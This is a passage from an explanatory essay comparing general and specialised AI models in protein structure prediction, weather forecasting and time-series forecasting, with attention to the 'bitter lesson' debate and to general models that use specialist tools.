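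On a test of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed 76% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of the correct position. Vina, a conventional docking program, placed 52%, even though it received the protein's real structure. AlphaFold 3 also beat tools that specialise in proteins bound to DNA or RNA. These results are some evidence for breadth within biochemistry, but AlphaFold 3 also differed from the other tools in design and training. Removing the built-in knowledge caused some new errors, such as the wrong handedness (like a left glove in place of a right one) in 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions on the same test.

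Apple's SimpleFold (2025) went much further. It has no triangle updates, no table of pairs and no search for related sequences, and it consists mostly of standard transformer layers. Let $x$ be the true positions of the atoms and $\epsilon$ a set of random positions. Training picks a point on the straight line between them,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x,$$

where $t$ is between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the direction $x - \epsilon$. If an atom starts at 2 on some axis and belongs at 10, the network should learn to move it by +8, wherever on the line it is. To predict a new structure, the program starts with random positions and follows the network's directions in small steps. The same method generates images.

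SimpleFold has a simpler design than AlphaFold 2, but its largest model has 3 billion weights, against about 93 million for AlphaFold 2. Apple compared them by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches its actual one. SimpleFold came close on a set of fairly ordinary proteins, averaging about 0.84 to AlphaFold 2's 0.86. It was clearly worse on the harder proteins from the 2020 competition, scoring about 0.72 to AlphaFold 2's 0.85.

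SimpleFold also depends on its predecessors. Experimenters have published a few hundred thousand protein structures, and Apple added roughly 9 million predicted by earlier networks, including AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold learned from these predictions much as Stockfish's first network learned from the handwritten evaluation it replaced. SimpleFold also takes its input from ESM-2, a language model trained only on protein sequences. ESM-2 probably supplies some of the information that AlphaFold 2 gets from related sequences.

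The sequence from AlphaFold 2 through AlphaFold 3 to SimpleFold mostly supports Sutton. Developers have removed successive pieces of hand-built structure and made up for most of the loss with data and compute. A general method has spread within the field, but it has not produced a general model. All three systems still work only with molecules, and SimpleFold, which has the least built-in knowledge, covers a narrower range than AlphaFold 3.

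These three systems were compared only with other molecular programs, so the results don't show whether they outperform a general language model. Intern-S1-Pro, the broad scientific model, beat another language model on tests about fluorescence and enzymes, but neither test required it to place atoms.

### Weather

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each will change from equations for motion, heat and moisture. People write approximations for anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) uses none of these equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now, $x_t$, and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the change over the next six hours:

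$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t, x_{t-1}).$$

The program then uses its prediction as the current state and repeats the process. Forty repetitions produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

GraphCast has only about 37 million weights and learned from 39 years of past weather. It beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. Each measure combined a variable, an altitude and a number of days ahead.

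Training it to minimise squared error encouraged vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 10 or 30 metres a second. A forecast of 20 is certain to be wrong, but its squared error is 100, while a forecast of either 10 or 30 has an average squared error of 200. DeepMind's GenCast (2024) avoids this by producing many separate forecasts, some with the storm and some without. It beat ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

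ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts. It reported that AIFS outperformed its physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It kept running the physics-based model, which works on a finer grid.

The learned weather models forecast without solving the equations of physics, but those equations still help produce their data. Observations don't cover the whole atmosphere, so GraphCast trained on a reconstruction that ECMWF had made by combining observations with a physics-based model. AIFS trained on the same reconstruction, and each of its forecasts starts from an estimate of current conditions made in a similar way. Stockfish likewise helped produce the training data for the chess-only transformer, and AlphaFold 2 helped produce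 SimpleFold's.

Physics-based forecasts may also keep an advantage in conditions outside the historical record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared GraphCast and other learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model did better, and the learned models tended to underestimate events more when the previous record was broken by a wider margin. People most need forecasts of these events to be right, so a high share of wins across 1,380 measures can give too favourable an impression of the learned models.

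Google's NeuralGCM (2024) combines physics with learning. It solves the equations for large-scale motion and learns the small-scale processes that people used to approximate by hand. It roughly matched the best systems of either kind on forecasts of up to about two weeks, and could also simulate decades of climate. Physical knowledge may stay useful longer than chess advice, since the equations for how air moves have few exceptions.

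The best evidence on breadth comes from weather forecasting itself. Microsoft first trained Aurora (2025) on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and detailed weather forecasts. It beat existing operational forecasts on most measures in all four areas, and it beat GraphCast on most measures at GraphCast's own task. Aurora has about 35 times as many weights as GraphCast, so its size could also explain that advantage. Fine-tuning also produced several specialised models from one broad starting point, so supporters of general models and supporters of specialised ones could both cite Aurora as a success.

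A language model would struggle even to read the input to a weather model. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at a single moment with 227 numbers for each of 1,038,240 points on the globe. That is about 236 million numbers, and writing them as text would take at least as many tokens. A developer could get round this format problem by attaching a weather network to a language model, as the Princeton team did with chess. The comparisons for GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora did not include a general language model, so the gap between narrow and general models is also unmeasured in weather.

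### Forecasting in other fields

Weather data, share prices, traffic and electricity use are all time series, which are sets of measurements taken at successive times. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no single network design can forecast all of these as well as designs made for each. They think this limit is permanent.

Their first reason is that each field depends on different outside information. A weather forecast needs a map of mountains and air pressure, and a share-price forecast needs the news. A general design usually receives only the column of numbers, without the outside information a specialist would use. The weather data in a common set of forecasting tests, for example, come from one station in Germany. GraphCast can detect a front approaching from hundreds of kilometres away, while a network with only the station's readings can't, however good its design.

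The second reason is a shortage of data. Ma and colleagues argue that a forecaster's error shrinks no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $T$ is the length of time that the data cover. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much history. An economist with 30 years of monthly figures would need another 90 years, and extra compute would not bring them any sooner. More frequent measurements would add little, because temperatures taken a second apart are nearly the same. In one large collection of forecasting data, four of the ten fields, including shares and health, have no more than 2,500 time points between them. Ma and colleagues conclude that people have to supply what the data lack, such as the laws of electrical circuits in forecasts for a power grid.

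This is a reasonable limit on the bitter lesson, similar to the argument about slow feedback, but it is less convincing as a case against broad models. Scarce data are usually a reason to train on other data as well, provided those data are relevant. Ma and colleagues think they mostly aren't, because different laws govern wind and share prices, but experiments would have to measure how much training on one helps to predict the other. A language model with no further training has already forecast series of numbers about as well as models built for the purpose.

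Their evidence is also indirect. They looked at three forecasting competitions and nine papers from fields such as finance and medicine. The best entries hardly ever used designs from research on general forecasting. In a share-price contest with 3,225 teams, for example, the winner combined hand-designed features with decision trees, a transformer and another standard network. This shows what successful teams chose, but the general designs might have done well if someone had entered them.

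Ma and colleagues write about architectures, which are closer to methods than to trained models. A team can train one general design from scratch on each dataset and get a separate narrow model each time. The failure of such designs would therefore count more against general methods than against a single broad model. Even so, the winners built their systems from transformers and other standard parts that work in many fields. Their additions by hand were mostly the choice of features and outside information. Ma and colleagues recommend two directions: forecasting systems designed for a single field, and general methods that learn how to adapt to each field, including language models that work as scientists. The second direction would leave the choice of features to a general system and the forecast to a specialised one.

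### General models that use specialist programs

General models already work with specialist programs in this way. In SMDD-Bench, a test listed by Doroshenko, general models design drug molecules with the help of Python and Boltz, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, with 40.2%. Astra wrote its own route-finding programs for unfamiliar games, and a model that programs well could do the same for chess. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a program much stronger than Magnus Carlsen is no longer particularly hard to create. Supporters of broad models can count these cases as successes because the user deals with one model, which chooses or writes the tools for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues can count them too, because a narrow program does the chemistry or the chess. The results favour neither prediction until the two sides agree whether they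 are judging the model's weights or the whole deployed system. Narrow models like Boltz still need developers to collect data and train a network, whereas if a general model writes a chess program for one game and then discards it, no one has to build or maintain a chess specialist in advance.
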